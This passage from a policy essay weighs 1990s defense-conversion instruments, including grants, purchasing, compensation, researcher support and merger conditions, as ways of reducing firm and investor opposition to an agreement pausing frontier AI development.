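Some of the resistance to an AI agreement might fade without any aid. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier to its rivals without making the world any safer. A binding agreement would remove that fear by stopping the rivals too. Several heads of AI companies said in September 2026 that they supported pacing frontier development, which suggests that competition is part of what keeps them from slowing down, but not that they would accept a halt lasting decades.

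Conversion money would not address other objections. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the concern that a government restraining its own industry could lose technological leadership to a foreign program. Someone who opposes an agreement for that reason needs assurance that the other side is complying, which a grant for medical software would not provide.

It is also unclear whether public opposition is the main obstacle. CNAS cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. It also notes that negative views of social media companies had produced little regulation. If the main opposition comes from firms and investors, a program for displaced workers might win over people who were not strongly opposed anyway.

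Governments could at least pass an aid program for AI firms before restrictions begin, whereas in the 1990s the aid followed the defense cuts. After Congress approved conversion money in October 1992, the Pentagon took about five months just to begin distributing it. The treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives countries 120 days to move all large chip clusters into monitored facilities. If an AI program moved at the Pentagon's speed, firms would have made their main decisions before the first payment. Passing the program earlier would make the help more useful and provide the first real test of whether firms changed their position once they could count on it.

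### Choosing among the instruments

A government could use several instruments, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

| Instrument | What the 1990s showed | What remains conjecture for AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-shared grants | TRP helped some products reach users, but often sped up work that companies had already planned | Whether grants could influence firms with billions in revenue |
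| Public purchasing | Small incentives got weapons programs to adopt new displays; TRP arranged no civilian orders | Whether agencies would buy permitted AI that firms would not otherwise build |
| Compensation | The Pentagon reimbursed part of the cost of mergers, not lost profits | Whether any affordable sum would satisfy investors |
| Support for researchers | Contractors' former employees got little help, but former Soviet weapons scientists found jobs through US programs | Whether pay would keep AI researchers away from banned work |
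| Conditions on mergers | Officials tested for savings to the Pentagon, not for civilian investment | Whether conditions could lead firms to redeploy or give up banned capacity |

Support for researchers looks the most promising, because it is directed at the people whose skills an agreement would most need to control. The Federation of American Scientists' *International Collaboration to Strengthen Domestic Critical Minerals Efforts* reports that, 25 years after the start of Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American program to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, the Pentagon agency responsible for it credited it with the employment of 22,000 former weapons scientists. That figure is impressive, but it comes from the agency itself and does not measure how many of the scientists would otherwise have sold their skills to another country.

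Former Soviet scientists were also much cheaper to help than AI researchers would be. Many had lost most of their income, so even a modest salary could matter, whereas an AI researcher may have several well-paid offers. Scher and colleagues mention another precedent, the secret program that brought German rocket engineers to the United States after the Second World War, and describe it as a way of controlling researchers by paying them well. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff they counted would cost a government $5 billion a year, about 70 percent of the Initiative's average annual cost in today's dollars. Supporting only the few hundred most important researchers would cost far less.

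Governments could attach conditions to the money, such as attending regular interviews and not working on restricted topics. They would have to decide whether to pay the researchers directly or through their old employers. Paying employers would be simpler, but it would help firms keep their teams together while waiting for the agreement to end.

Public purchasing has the best historical record of the policy tools aimed at firms, though that record comes mostly from military buyers. Powers and Markusen mention a federal highway program as one of the few civilian initiatives of the 1990s that used government purchasing to stimulate new technology, and only to a limited extent. CNAS recommends that governments use their purchasing to signal demand for safe and secure AI. Governments could also buy AI products for permitted uses to support those uses, although CNAS does not propose that. Agencies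 would need to choose products carefully, because buying more access to an existing general model would increase a firm's revenue without giving its training researchers new work.

Compensation would address investors' losses most directly, but it would be by far the most expensive option. Anthropic alone had spending commitments of about $900 billion, so covering a tenth of them would cost $90 billion. A promise of compensation could also encourage firms to sign more contracts before an agreement. Governments could limit this by covering only contracts signed before a fixed date. They might do better to buy unwanted chips than to pay for lost growth, because they could then decide how many chips to keep running.

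The case for cost-shared grants is weakest at large firms, for the same reasons that TRP's effect was hard to find. The grants might still be useful to universities, hospitals and small companies that wanted to hire people leaving frontier laboratories. The money would then support external conversion, and none of it would go to the frontier firm.

Merger conditions would matter only if AI firms started to merge, but they would cost the government little. In the 1990s, the Pentagon paid part of the costs of some defense mergers. It could have asked those companies in return to continue promising civilian projects or fund new ones, as critics of the payments would have liked. Under an AI agreement, regulators could approve a merger on the condition that the new firm moved some of its chips to systems that only run models, or released researchers from contracts that kept them from joining other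 employers. No agency tried anything similar with defense firms, so there is no evidence on whether companies would accept such terms or abandon the merger.
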